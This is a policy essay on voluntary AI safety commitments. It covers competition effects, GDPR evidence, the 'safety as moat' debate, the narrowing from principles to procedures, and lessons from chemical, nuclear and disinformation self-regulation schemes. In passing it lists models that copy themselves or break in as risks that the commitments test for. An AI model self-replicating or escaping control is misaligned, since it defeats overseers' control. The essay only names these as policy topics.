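A public report may be worth more to a small firm than to a large one. A hospital buying software already knows Microsoft but has no reason to know a start-up with a dozen employees. The start-up can show the hospital its report on an OECD website. Bogen and colleagues found that some smaller developers wrote long, audit-style reports citing several technical standards, apparently to seem more mature than their size suggested. Others used the report partly to advertise their expertise in compliance.

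Large firms don't always have good records either. In Wang and colleagues' scoring, Apple came last and Anthropic scored higher than the much larger Google and Microsoft, although members of the Frontier Model Forum did best as a group.

The advantage could move to large firms if buyers began to expect a report. Bogen and colleagues propose that governments and large organisations that use AI count a meaningful report in a supplier's favour when awarding contracts, choosing partners or funding projects. This would give companies a better reason to take part, which many schemes fail for lack of. But it would also penalise companies that declined, so a start-up that couldn't spare the staff to write a report would be at a disadvantage to a competitor that could, even if the start-up's product was just as safe.

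So far this is only a proposal, and no published case shows that a company won or lost a contract because of a Hiroshima report or a signature on a pledge. A researcher could look for one by checking whether tender documents mention these commitments, then comparing signatories with similarly sized non-signatories that bid for the same work.

### What happened after the EU's data protection law

AI commitments are too recent for a good study of their effect on competition, but economists have studied a heavier burden, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It took effect in May 2018 and governs how organisations handle personal data.

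Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. One week afterwards, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and vendor market concentration rose by 17%, largely because vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share.

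The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' market shares. Three hypothetical vendors with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the largest vendor takes ten percentage points from the smallest, the shares become 60%, 30% and 10%, and the total rises by about a fifth, to 0.46. A rise of 17% is therefore substantial, but it doesn't mean that small vendors vanished.

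By the end of 2018, the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had faded, although the effect persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators scrutinised most.

This result fits the argument about trust better than the one about fixed costs. The websites made the cuts, and the vendors' own compliance bills need not have played any part. A site could share responsibility for what its vendors did with visitors' data, so dropping an obscure vendor was a cheap precaution. (Some sites may simply have kept the vendors they found most useful, which tended to be the big ones.)

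*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares funding for young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to American companies, European ones completed fewer funding rounds and raised less money. The same method, difference-in-differences, could reveal the effect of a pledge. Less investment leaves established firms with fewer challengers, though it doesn't necessarily make a market more concentrated.

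These findings only partly apply to AI commitments. Nervous buyers may again prefer a supplier they have heard of, particularly if banks and hospitals start asking AI companies for outside audits. But the GDPR is compulsory, restricts what companies may do with data as well as requiring documentation, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Nobody risks a fine for buying software from a developer that hasn't signed an AI pledge, so any similar effect should be much weaker, and the 17% figure can't be used to predict its size.

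### The claim that safety is a moat

In business, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. Critics who use the word about AI safety usually mean that the leading firms support rules they can afford to follow but their challengers can't. A related term, regulatory capture, describes an industry gaining control over the rules meant to restrain it.

Townhall's *What’s Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026), an opinion column on a conservative American website, argues that each new rule brings fixed costs that large firms can absorb more easily, because OpenAI can hire a building full of lawyers and "three guys in a garage cannot". The column doesn't measure those costs. It also claims that three firms already earn nearly 90% of AI revenue. If that's right, the market became concentrated while most of the safety rules were still voluntary, so something other than mandatory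 rules must be mainly responsible.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, is the most powerful person to have made a version of the claim. He was already worried a year before the Accord, when he said in a speech in Seoul in September 2025 that AI could bring the first real competitive challenge to the big technology companies in decades. He feared that a hasty regulatory response would "further entrench Big Tech incumbents" (FTC, 2025).

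Ferguson was harsher in September 2026, after Amodei called for slower AI development and for permission under antitrust law to coordinate the slowdown with rivals. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, "They’re asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He described this as his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. AI Central reports that he has called the labs' safety campaign a moat strategy, but the phrase in the published quotation is "barriers to entry".

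Ferguson's remarks concerned binding rules and an antitrust exemption, not voluntary pledges. AI Central connects them to pledges by pointing to the Accord's suggestion that its steps could become law. If they did, the six signatories would already comply, while smaller competitors, independent researchers and developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) would have to set up the same processes from scratch.

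Open-weight developers have a particular reason to worry, because the Accord's first layer calls for a company to monitor its models in use, and a company can't monitor a model running on a stranger's computer. A law that copied this layer without changes would give these developers a duty they couldn't perform. Meta has released the weights of many of its models but still signed the Accord, so it presumably expects some flexibility.

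Not all smaller developers object to voluntary commitments themselves. Cohere, a Canadian firm, signed both the White House and Seoul commitments, but its Aidan Gomez criticised Amodei's proposal as another attempt by "Silicon Valley incumbents" to shape regulation. He wrote on his blog that a few companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Safety talks may not need such a waiver. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for one and that several experts thought existing law already allowed companies to share information about cybersecurity.

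### How well the moat argument holds up

Defenders of the commitments can answer that very few firms build frontier models, so very few would face the duties. Any new entrant must already pay for enormous computing power. If a company spends $200 million training a model, a $500,000 safety programme adds 0.25% to the cost. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, attributes the incumbents' advantage to their control of computing infrastructure, training data, foundation models and distribution channels. It predicts that the industry will become less competitive, but for reasons that would remain without any safety pledges.

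Ferguson has made a similar point. In August 2026, a month before his remarks about barriers to entry, he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and saw the greater competitive risks in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). His later remarks are compatible with this, because he was warning that a bad law could make the market less competitive, not claiming that he had already found such barriers.

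Legislators can also exempt small firms with a size threshold, as California did by reserving many of SB 53's duties for large developers. This answers most of the objection that a law favours large firms, provided the threshold is high enough and rises as training gets more expensive. A threshold helps small firms less under voluntary schemes, because a corporate customer that copies the Accord's four layers into its standard supplier questionnaire may send the same questions to suppliers of every size.

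Some large firms also oppose the rules that supposedly protect them. Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes how OpenAI's Sam Altman called regulation "essential" before Congress, then lobbied against a minor safety provision 15 months later. These cases weaken the idea that big firms want regulation in general, but a firm may still support rules that match its existing practice and oppose the ones that would force it to change.

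The Accord fits the moat theory poorly in one respect, because by AI Central's own account it commits its signatories to less than they had publicly demanded. A company trying to burden its rivals would want heavy duties that applied to those rivals, and the Accord doesn't impose any. AI Central answers that the benefit comes later, when the text becomes law. That may happen, but the signatories would then face penalties too, and Congress could tighten the wording, as the EU's drafters did.

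The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that Ferguson wants to avoid new rules, rely on existing legal tools and hold developers responsible for what their agents do. Under this approach, a small firm would avoid a yearly compliance bill, but one large judgment might bankrupt it, while a company with billions in revenue could afford to pay.

Lower relative cost is the best documented of the three possible advantages, though the only evidence is what companies and other participants have said. The advantage in trust is inferred from how buyers behaved under a much stricter law. The evidence for influence is press reports about who drafted the Accord and who took part in talks on vetting models. These reports rely mostly on unnamed sources, but they suggest that a few large firms had access that smaller ones lacked. Whether that access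 becomes a competitive advantage depends on a law that Congress hasn't passed.

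## Has reporting displaced principles?

Reporting has partly displaced principles. Since 2024 the commitments AI companies sign have dealt mostly with procedures for preventing severe harms and have barely mentioned fairness, privacy or human rights. Governments still endorse those broader principles and have added to them, but no longer include them in the commitments leading developers sign. It's less clear how much the public has lost, because the principles did little to restrain companies when nobody could check whether they were being followed.

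In this debate, a principle is a general aim that should guide how people build and use AI. The best-known list is in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles are inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency; safety and security; and accountability. Human oversight comes under human rights, where the original wording called for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination".

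A procedure is a task that somebody can finish, such as running a test, comparing the result with a threshold, filling in a template or hiring an auditor. Principles and procedures overlap somewhat, since the 2019 principles also called for record-keeping and systematic risk management.

Critics complain that companies complete procedures instead of thinking about what their systems are for, and that attention has narrowed from rights and social harms to catastrophes and security. These complaints are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other. For example, a long questionnaire about discrimination is procedural but covers a social harm, while a promise never to help anyone build a biological weapon is a principle about a catastrophe.

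### When procedure replaces purpose

The accounting scholar Michael Power made the classic argument about procedure in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book on the spread of auditing through British public life. An auditor can't easily observe whether a school teaches well, for example, so the auditor checks the school's system for monitoring its own teaching. The school learns to produce records that an auditor can check. Eventually people treat a clean audit as proof of good teaching, even though nobody has observed a lesson.

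Something similar could happen in AI. Suppose a company builds a system that scores welfare claimants for likely fraud. It red-teams the model, secures the weights, publishes a model card and files a Hiroshima report, and an outside auditor confirms that its controls work. The company could do all of this conscientiously without anyone asking whether a government should stop a person's benefits because of a score. The OECD principles bear more directly on that question, because they call for giving people harmed by an AI system's output enough information to challenge it.

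Bogen and colleagues similarly warn that unless readers of the Hiroshima reports learn how companies carry out the practices they describe, both readers and companies may come to see the reports as one more compliance effort or public relations exercise. They present this as a risk rather than a finding, but some of the reports do fit Power's description. Telecoms operators and IT services firms wrote methodical accounts of their ethics committees, security protocols and legal reviews, but engaged little with problems specific to AI. These firms had extended their existing procedures to AI without changing them much.

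The questionnaire's designers did try to connect the reporting to the principles behind it. The G7 adopted guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, alongside a more detailed code for developers, and Bogen and colleagues describe the reporting as a link between principles and daily practice. They also suggest asking whether a company's governance covers everyday harms as well as frontier ones. A form can therefore raise social questions if its designers include them, but it's harder to write a question that makes a company reconsider a profitable product.

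Critics also need to show that companies thought harder about purpose before they had so much reporting to do, and there is little evidence that they did.

### Has the subject narrowed?

The complaint about subject matter is easier to test, because the texts are public. The table shows whether each text mentions a topic, though a text can mention a topic without requiring much. It uses the OECD's original wording, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments, and the Accord wording that The Western Journal reproduced.

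| Topic | OECD principles, 2019 | White House, 2023 | Hiroshima code, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Human rights and democratic values | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Protecting children | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Effects on workers | Yes | Training only | Training only | No | No |
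| Helping people challenge an AI decision | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Biological and chemical threats | No | Yes | Yes | Each firm chooses its severe risks | Yes |
| Hacking | Digital security in general | Yes | Yes | Each firm chooses its severe risks | Yes |
| Responsibility inside the company | In general terms | Trust and safety teams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Informing the public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | No |

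The two texts from 2023 don't support the complaint very well. Their drafters kept the social risks and added catastrophic ones. The White House text, for example, lists bias and discrimination as red-teaming topics alongside weapons and models that copy themselves. But neither text covers a person's ability to challenge an AI decision, so one of the more demanding OECD ideas had already disappeared by then.

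The commitments narrowed most clearly in Seoul, where firms reaffirmed the White House practices in different words. Their promise to red-team for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns became a promise to red-team for "severe and novel threats". They repeated their promise of research on societal risks but dropped its references to bias, discrimination and privacy. The new provisions on frameworks and thresholds cover only severe risks.

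The Accord is narrower still. The only specific risks in its four layers are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and break-ins by the models themselves. Its wording allows other subjects but would not oblige a company to include discrimination or privacy.

Meanwhile, governments were broadening their own principles. On 3 May 2024, less than three weeks before the Seoul summit, the OECD revised its AI principles to cover misinformation, deliberate and accidental misuse, and environmental sustainability. It also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* puts the number of jurisdictions that endorse the principles at 47, including the European Union. Britain and South Korea, which obtained the Seoul promises, both belong to the OECD and evidently saw no conflict between broad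 principles for AI in general and narrower promises from a few developers.

This division of labour has a reasonable defence. The OECD principles also apply to banks, employers and public agencies, which are often the ones making unfair decisions with AI. Voluntary commitments also add most where the law requires little. The OECD noted in 2019 that laws on human rights, consumer protection and personal data already covered some of these problems, but in 2023 companies generally had no legal duty to test whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen.

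The defence is weaker if those laws don't cover the harm. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the laws' effect on AI was variable and limited in scope. People may also not notice the harm. A job applicant whom a model ranked last might assume somebody else was better qualified.

Companies' reporting has narrowed less than the commitments they sign. By the end of 2024, according to Wang and colleagues' scores, seven of the 16 White House signatories had reported on their models' effects on society and five had published safety evaluations. Cohere, IBM and Nvidia had done only the first, and Meta only the second. Reporting on catastrophic risks had evidently not displaced reporting on social ones by then, though most of the frameworks written for the Seoul commitments came later.

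In the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to disclose tests of their models' abilities and risks, but two of the topics they were most secretive about were how people used the models and what effects this had. This matters for fairness because even a better test for bias before release can't show how many people a deployed system later treats unfairly. Nothing in the index suggests that work on catastrophic risks caused the secrecy.

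### What principles achieved on their own

The strongest reply to people who want a return to principles is that companies have had plenty of them. Mittelstadt counted at least 84 public and private initiatives that had produced statements of AI ethics by 2019. He noticed that many of the statements resembled the principles of medical ethics, and asked whether such principles would work as well outside medicine.

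"Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI", a 2019 paper by Brent Mittelstadt, gives four reasons why principles may work less well in AI development than in medicine. Doctors share the aim of helping a patient and have a legal duty to put that patient's interests first, while AI developers answer to employers and shareholders. Medicine has a long professional history, including scandals that led to specific rules. It also has established ways of turning a principle into a decision about a particular case, such as ethics committees. Finally, a negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, while a programmer doesn't usually need a licence.

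People can also agree on a principle while disagreeing about what it requires. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found that guidelines from around the world were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially on what these principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for applying AI ethics, describes the gap between principles and practice as large.

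Two definitions of fairness can conflict so that no model satisfies both, even with perfect predictions. Suppose 100 people from each of two neighbourhoods apply for a loan, and 60 from the first and 40 from the second would repay it. If fairness means lending to exactly those who would repay, a perfect model approves 60 and 40. If it means approving the same number from each neighbourhood, say 50, the model has to refuse ten people from the first who would repay and accept ten from the second who would default. A lender that promises only to be "fair" can use either definition and claim to have kept its promise.

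Research on codes of ethics supports Mittelstadt's pessimism. He cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, in which merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and built them into their culture. He also reports that people often follow codes in letter rather than spirit, or as a "checklist". Critics now say the same of reporting, so returning to principles wouldn't necessarily make companies more thoughtful.

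### Google's withdrawn pledge

Google's promise on weapons and surveillance is the best-known example of a principle that didn't last. In 2018, after protests over Project Maven, the company published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

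The promise had some value while it lasted. Google let the Maven contract lapse, and Mittelstadt saw the staff protests as some cause for hope. But he warned that a threat to a company's reputation matters only as long as the public remembers the issue. Seven years after making the promise, Google was able to drop it with a blog post.

Google's pledge "we will not build weapons" failed because Google could delete it whenever it liked. The pledge was far more specific than "we will be fair", so its failure doesn't quite prove that principles are too vague to work. Safety frameworks have the same weakness, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew its unconditional commitment to pause.

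Google replaced its list of things it would not build with a promise to use human oversight, due diligence and feedback to keep its work in line with, among other things, widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It kept its general language about human rights. Google also published a revised safety framework on the same day. This is perhaps the clearest case of procedure displacing principle, although the framework already existed and probably didn't cause Google to delete the list.

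### Scoring "protecting children"

The White House commitments show that it is hard for outsiders to hold companies to a broad principle. Wang and colleagues found the promises on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children exceptionally broad and difficult to judge.

The researchers point out that a company could protect children by blocking sexual images of them or by monitoring how young children use its chatbot. These are quite different tasks, and the commitment doesn't specify either. At least ten of the 16 firms earned the point for protecting children, because the researchers accepted any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

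Only two firms passed the more demanding test for trust and safety teams. Firms may have done more for children than for these teams, but the scores also depended on the standards the researchers chose, because the White House hadn't set any. Earning a point therefore didn't prove very much, and a company that scored zero could fairly object that it had never agreed to the test.

A precise promise would avoid this. A company might commit to having an outside child-safety group test its image generator before every release, and to publishing how often the safeguards failed. Anyone could then check whether it had kept its word. But a promise written in July 2023 about images would not have covered the later worry about teenagers forming intense relationships with chatbots. A broad principle such as "protecting children" is harder to score, but it covers that problem and unforeseen ones that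 come with new technology.

### How much has been lost?

The defenders of procedure have the better argument about vague promises, because the public loses little when a company drops an empty one. If a company could satisfy "advancing privacy" with almost any privacy project, leaving that promise out of the Accord probably doesn't change how the company behaves. The Accord's promise to hire an outside auditor is narrower, but the public is more likely to find out if a company breaks it.

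The choice of subjects is harder to defend. Companies can test for bias just as they can test for dangerous knowledge of biology, so the need for something checkable doesn't explain why the Seoul and Accord texts leave bias out. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes internal audits that start from a company's declared principles. A company that had promised to avoid unfair bias would list the ways a new system could break that promise, and its auditors would test for them before release. Managers would then have to decide how to handle any failures. The Accord's signatories already have to set up internal teams and outside audits, so they could add this work without creating a new institution.

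Mittelstadt warns, however, that companies may oversimplify an ethical problem to make it computable. In the loan example, an audit can show whether a lender approves equal numbers of applicants from two neighbourhoods, but somebody has to decide first whether it should. If the company's engineers choose the definition of fairness that is easiest to measure, they will be making a political decision that looks like a technical one.

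The most serious loss is the disappearance of promises about how AI will be used. A company can use a threshold to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, but not whether to sell a safe and reliable model for mass surveillance. Better testing might make that sale easier, because the buyer would trust the product more. Companies need a separate list of uses they refuse. Such a list can be quite easy to check, because a contract to build a prohibited weapon breaks the promise however carefully the company tested the system.

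## What happened with voluntary programmes in other industries?

Voluntary programmes in older industries have usually achieved less than their sponsors claimed. The chemical industry's own scheme did not make its members cut pollution faster than other firms. Economists still disagree about whether a government scheme for toxic chemicals did any better. The nuclear industry has the best reputation for policing itself, but it also had a regulator that could shut down a plant.

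Researchers can say this much about chemicals because US manufacturers have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals since 1987, whether or not they belong to a voluntary scheme. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires these reports by law and makes them public in a database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members before and after a scheme begins, as in the earlier worked example of additionality.

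### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the whole industry's reputation had suffered. The association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices.

The codes specified what firms should do but not what they should achieve. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it decided by how much and could comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress every year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

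In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested the programme using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry.

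Members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began, and in the simpler of the two models they also improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme had made members worse, but more confident that it hadn't helped.

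Members of Responsible Care improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry began improving faster. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Members' emissions also fell, so anyone who looked only at members might have credited the programme.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, pointed out weaknesses in this result. The simpler model didn't correct for the fact that firms chose whether to join, and the other relied on the few plants that changed status during the period. The output data were also poor, since a plant whose production had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

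Their solution was to predict whether a firm would join from the circumstances of its other plants. If Dow Chemical faces political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join Responsible Care, but that pressure shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. Any difference in Louisiana is then more likely to come from membership. In the published paper, members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. An earlier draft had found no change on average and a rise of 7–9% in some versions of the model. The size of the effect evidently depends on the method, but neither the draft nor the published paper found that members reduced their pollution more than other firms.

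Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce emissions. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. This may be because firms need less outside pressure to prevent harm that they would suffer themselves. An explosion destroys the owner's equipment and injures its staff, while neighbours bear much of the harm from emissions.

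### Outside certification

The lack of outside checks was an obvious explanation for the poor results on pollution, and the association later added such checks. From 2005 every member had to have accredited auditors examine its headquarters and plants, with the first audits to be completed by the end of 2007.

Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had, on average, no statistically significant effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) applied a similar method to 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

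Outside checks may still be useful despite these results. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but not how much it emitted, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explained in an early draft of the emissions study. Government rules also grew to cover 75% of the activities in Responsible Care by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so the auditors were often checking things that firms already had to do.

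The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, for which the evidence is more encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues report that the two most systematic studies of that standard found larger pollution cuts at certified plants. So auditing a management system can help, but a company that passes may still pollute as much as before. The audits promised in the White House Accord have the same weakness.

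### The 33/50 programme

Unlike Responsible Care, the EPA's 33/50 programme had a numerical target. The agency launched it in 1991 to cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, accounting for over 60% of the 1988 emissions. The target was national, so no company had to accept one of its own, and companies could refuse to join or drop out without penalty. The EPA offered participants publicity, certificates and a chance to share information about cleaner technology.

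According to *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011), the EPA reported that the country had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) attributes part of the reduction to the programme. It studied chemical firms from 1991 to 1993 and found, after accounting for firms choosing whether to join, that participation led to a statistically significant decline in toxic releases. Participation also lowered firms' current return on investment, which suggests that they had spent real money. Expected long-run profitability rose, however, so investors seem to have expected the spending to pay off.

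Later researchers doubted that the programme had caused so much of the decline. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) gives several reasons. The EPA measured from 1988, which let companies claim credit for cuts they had made before the programme existed. The chemicals were also due to come under stricter air pollution rules, which gave firms a reason to act early. And two of the 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, so governments had already agreed to phase them out. Those two made up about 14% of the total in 1988 and fell by 86%, while the other 15 fell by 40%, so the two account for roughly a quarter of the whole reduction.

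Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, looked at firms in 19 industry groups and concluded that emissions had fallen because of an independent trend. But most researchers had counted all of a company's plants as participants, while in Bi and Khanna's data only 1,033 of the participating companies' 5,832 plants had joined. When Bi and Khanna instead compared plants that had joined with those that hadn't, they found that participants' releases fell at a 35% higher annual rate. Plants that joined in the first year accounted for most of the difference. In the published version of the study, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), they also found significantly faster reductions among participants.

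Vidovic and Khanna also used plant-level data but reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined, and the plants that had made their own commitment did no better than the others. This comparison removes differences between companies that join and companies that don't. However, if a company's promise led it to clean up all its plants, the comparison would miss that effect. The dispute remains open, even though the programme had a clear target, a baseline and compulsory data.

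### The nuclear industry

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects its members' plants with teams that include staff from other nuclear companies. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the classic account of its success. The title refers to the companies' position after the accident, when a disaster at any one plant could turn the public against them all.

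INPO has no legal authority over its members, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, but it can put pressure on them in other ways. According to slides published by the Washington research institute CSIS, INPO's ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. If a plant's managers don't fix a problem, INPO can take it to the company's board, and the pressure can lead to new leadership or even a shutdown. The companies help to develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, but it had more authority after a review by senior executives.

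INPO also had the backing of the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox, who quote Rees, report that INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown.

INPO's reports are confidential, which complicates the earlier criticism that the Accord lets companies keep their auditors' findings private. Ellis, who is hardly neutral as a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality among the things that make its system of accountability work, along with numerical grades, tough language and insurance rates. But the public could tolerate the secrecy because the NRC was inspecting the same plants, and the Accord has no equivalent regulator.

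The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than its reputation suggests. Every American company that runs nuclear plants belongs to it, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where nearly all firms join a scheme at about the same time. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO and the stricter rules probably both made plants safer, but nobody can measure how much INPO contributed.

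Admirers of INPO have generally wanted similar bodies to supplement regulation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a co-chairman of the presidential commission investigating it said the commission might propose such a body for offshore drilling, alongside strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). When the nuclear industry proposed replacing some NRC inspections with self-assessments, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) objected that a regulator could stop inspecting a reactor because of its good record, then treat the lack of findings as proof that the record was deserved.

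### The EU's disinformation code

The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation is closer to the AI pledges, because in it technology companies promised to deal with a problem that outsiders could barely measure. The European Commission brought the large online platforms and the advertising industry together in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal and Russian interference in the 2016 US election. They agreed on five broad commitments, including closing fake accounts and making political advertising more transparent. Each company chose the commitments that suited its services and wrote an annual assessment of its own performance.

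In 2020 the Commission reviewed the code and found that companies applied it unevenly and that it lacked common indicators for judging them. A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. The largest platforms had to report every six months, with figures for individual countries.

More detailed promises didn't stop companies from leaving. Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous autumn, withdrew in May 2023. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not adopt the code's fact-checking commitments for its search results or YouTube. Google could reject one of the code's more demanding parts and stay in the code because signatories still chose their own commitments.

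The code has been part of the EU's Digital Services Act since 1 July 2025. Signing is still voluntary, but a very large platform that signs must have independent auditors check each year whether it is keeping its commitments. The Commission also uses the code as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform is dealing with disinformation as the law requires. A platform that is outside the code, such as X, formerly Twitter, still has legal duties under the Act and can be fined for breaching them. The EU uses a similar arrangement for its code of practice on AI.

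The code's history mainly shows how a voluntary text became more specific and then gained legal force. It can't show whether the code reduced disinformation, because people disagree about what counts as disinformation and the platforms hold most of the data.

### Evidence from other programmes

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, by the EPA economists Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), reviews evidence on many more programmes. The table shows some of the results it collected.

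| US programme | Result |
|---|---|
| Climate Wise, a federal programme on climate change | Participants improved, but the gains disappeared after one or two years |
| Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Registry | Participants' emissions rose while non-participants' fell |
| Sustainable Slopes, for ski resorts | No difference in the first five years |
| Strategic Goals Program | No early difference, but participants made more progress later |
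| Green Lights, for efficient lighting | Energy efficiency improved, though participants would have made some of the upgrades anyway |
| State pollution-prevention programmes | Toxic releases 10–15% lower for the average plant than in states without such a programme |

The record is mixed, with mostly modest successes. The magazine Resources (2007) reached a similar verdict after reviewing case studies of several programmes. It found no "truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvements" and concluded that voluntary programmes are hard to justify where people want major changes in behaviour. Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008) reports disappointing results from Darnall and Sides's pooled analysis of nine earlier studies. Darnall blamed weak goals and participants that took credit for joining without meeting the programme's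 requirements.

Griffiths and colleagues also ran their own test of an Ohio programme called Tox-Minus. In 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of the biggest emitters to set five-year goals for cutting their emissions. Forty-four accepted, and nine other plants joined. All 53 reported their progress in the first year, but only 42 did in the second.

The invited plants significantly reduced their air emissions whether or not they joined. A plausible reason is that companies learned from the invitation that the regulator had noticed them, and their managers may have feared compulsory limits if the voluntary approach failed. Joining was still associated with larger cuts in the pollutants that the Clean Air Act already covered. These results suggest that some of the benefit people attribute to a pledge comes from the attention of the government that asked for it.

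### Which conditions do AI pledges meet?

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King identifies three features of successful programmes: pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a way to change the rules as circumstances change. The cases above suggest that a measurable target, a penalty, and damage that spreads from one firm to the others also matter. The table compares them with the AI pledges.

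| Condition | Responsible Care | 33/50 | INPO | AI pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | No | For the country, not for each firm | Standards and numerical grades | Rarely |
| Outside checking | From 2005, of management systems | Compulsory public data | Peer inspections and a regulator | Auditors promised in the Accord; evaluators at two firms |
| Penalty | Expulsion possible, but never used by the time of the studies | None | Insurance costs and pressure to shut down | None in the pledges themselves |
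| Threat of law | Yes | Yes | A regulator already in place | Strong in the EU and California, weak in Washington |
| Damage shared by all firms | Yes | Little | Yes | Partly |

The chemical industry faced both the threat of law and shared damage, but Responsible Care still didn't reduce pollution faster. These conditions may lead an industry to start a programme without being enough to make it work. Part of the difficulty, according to Lenox (2004) in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, is that the whole industry often suffers if self-regulation fails, so each firm is tempted to let the others do the work. King and Lenox add that chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can improve by changing public opinion without cutting its members' emissions.

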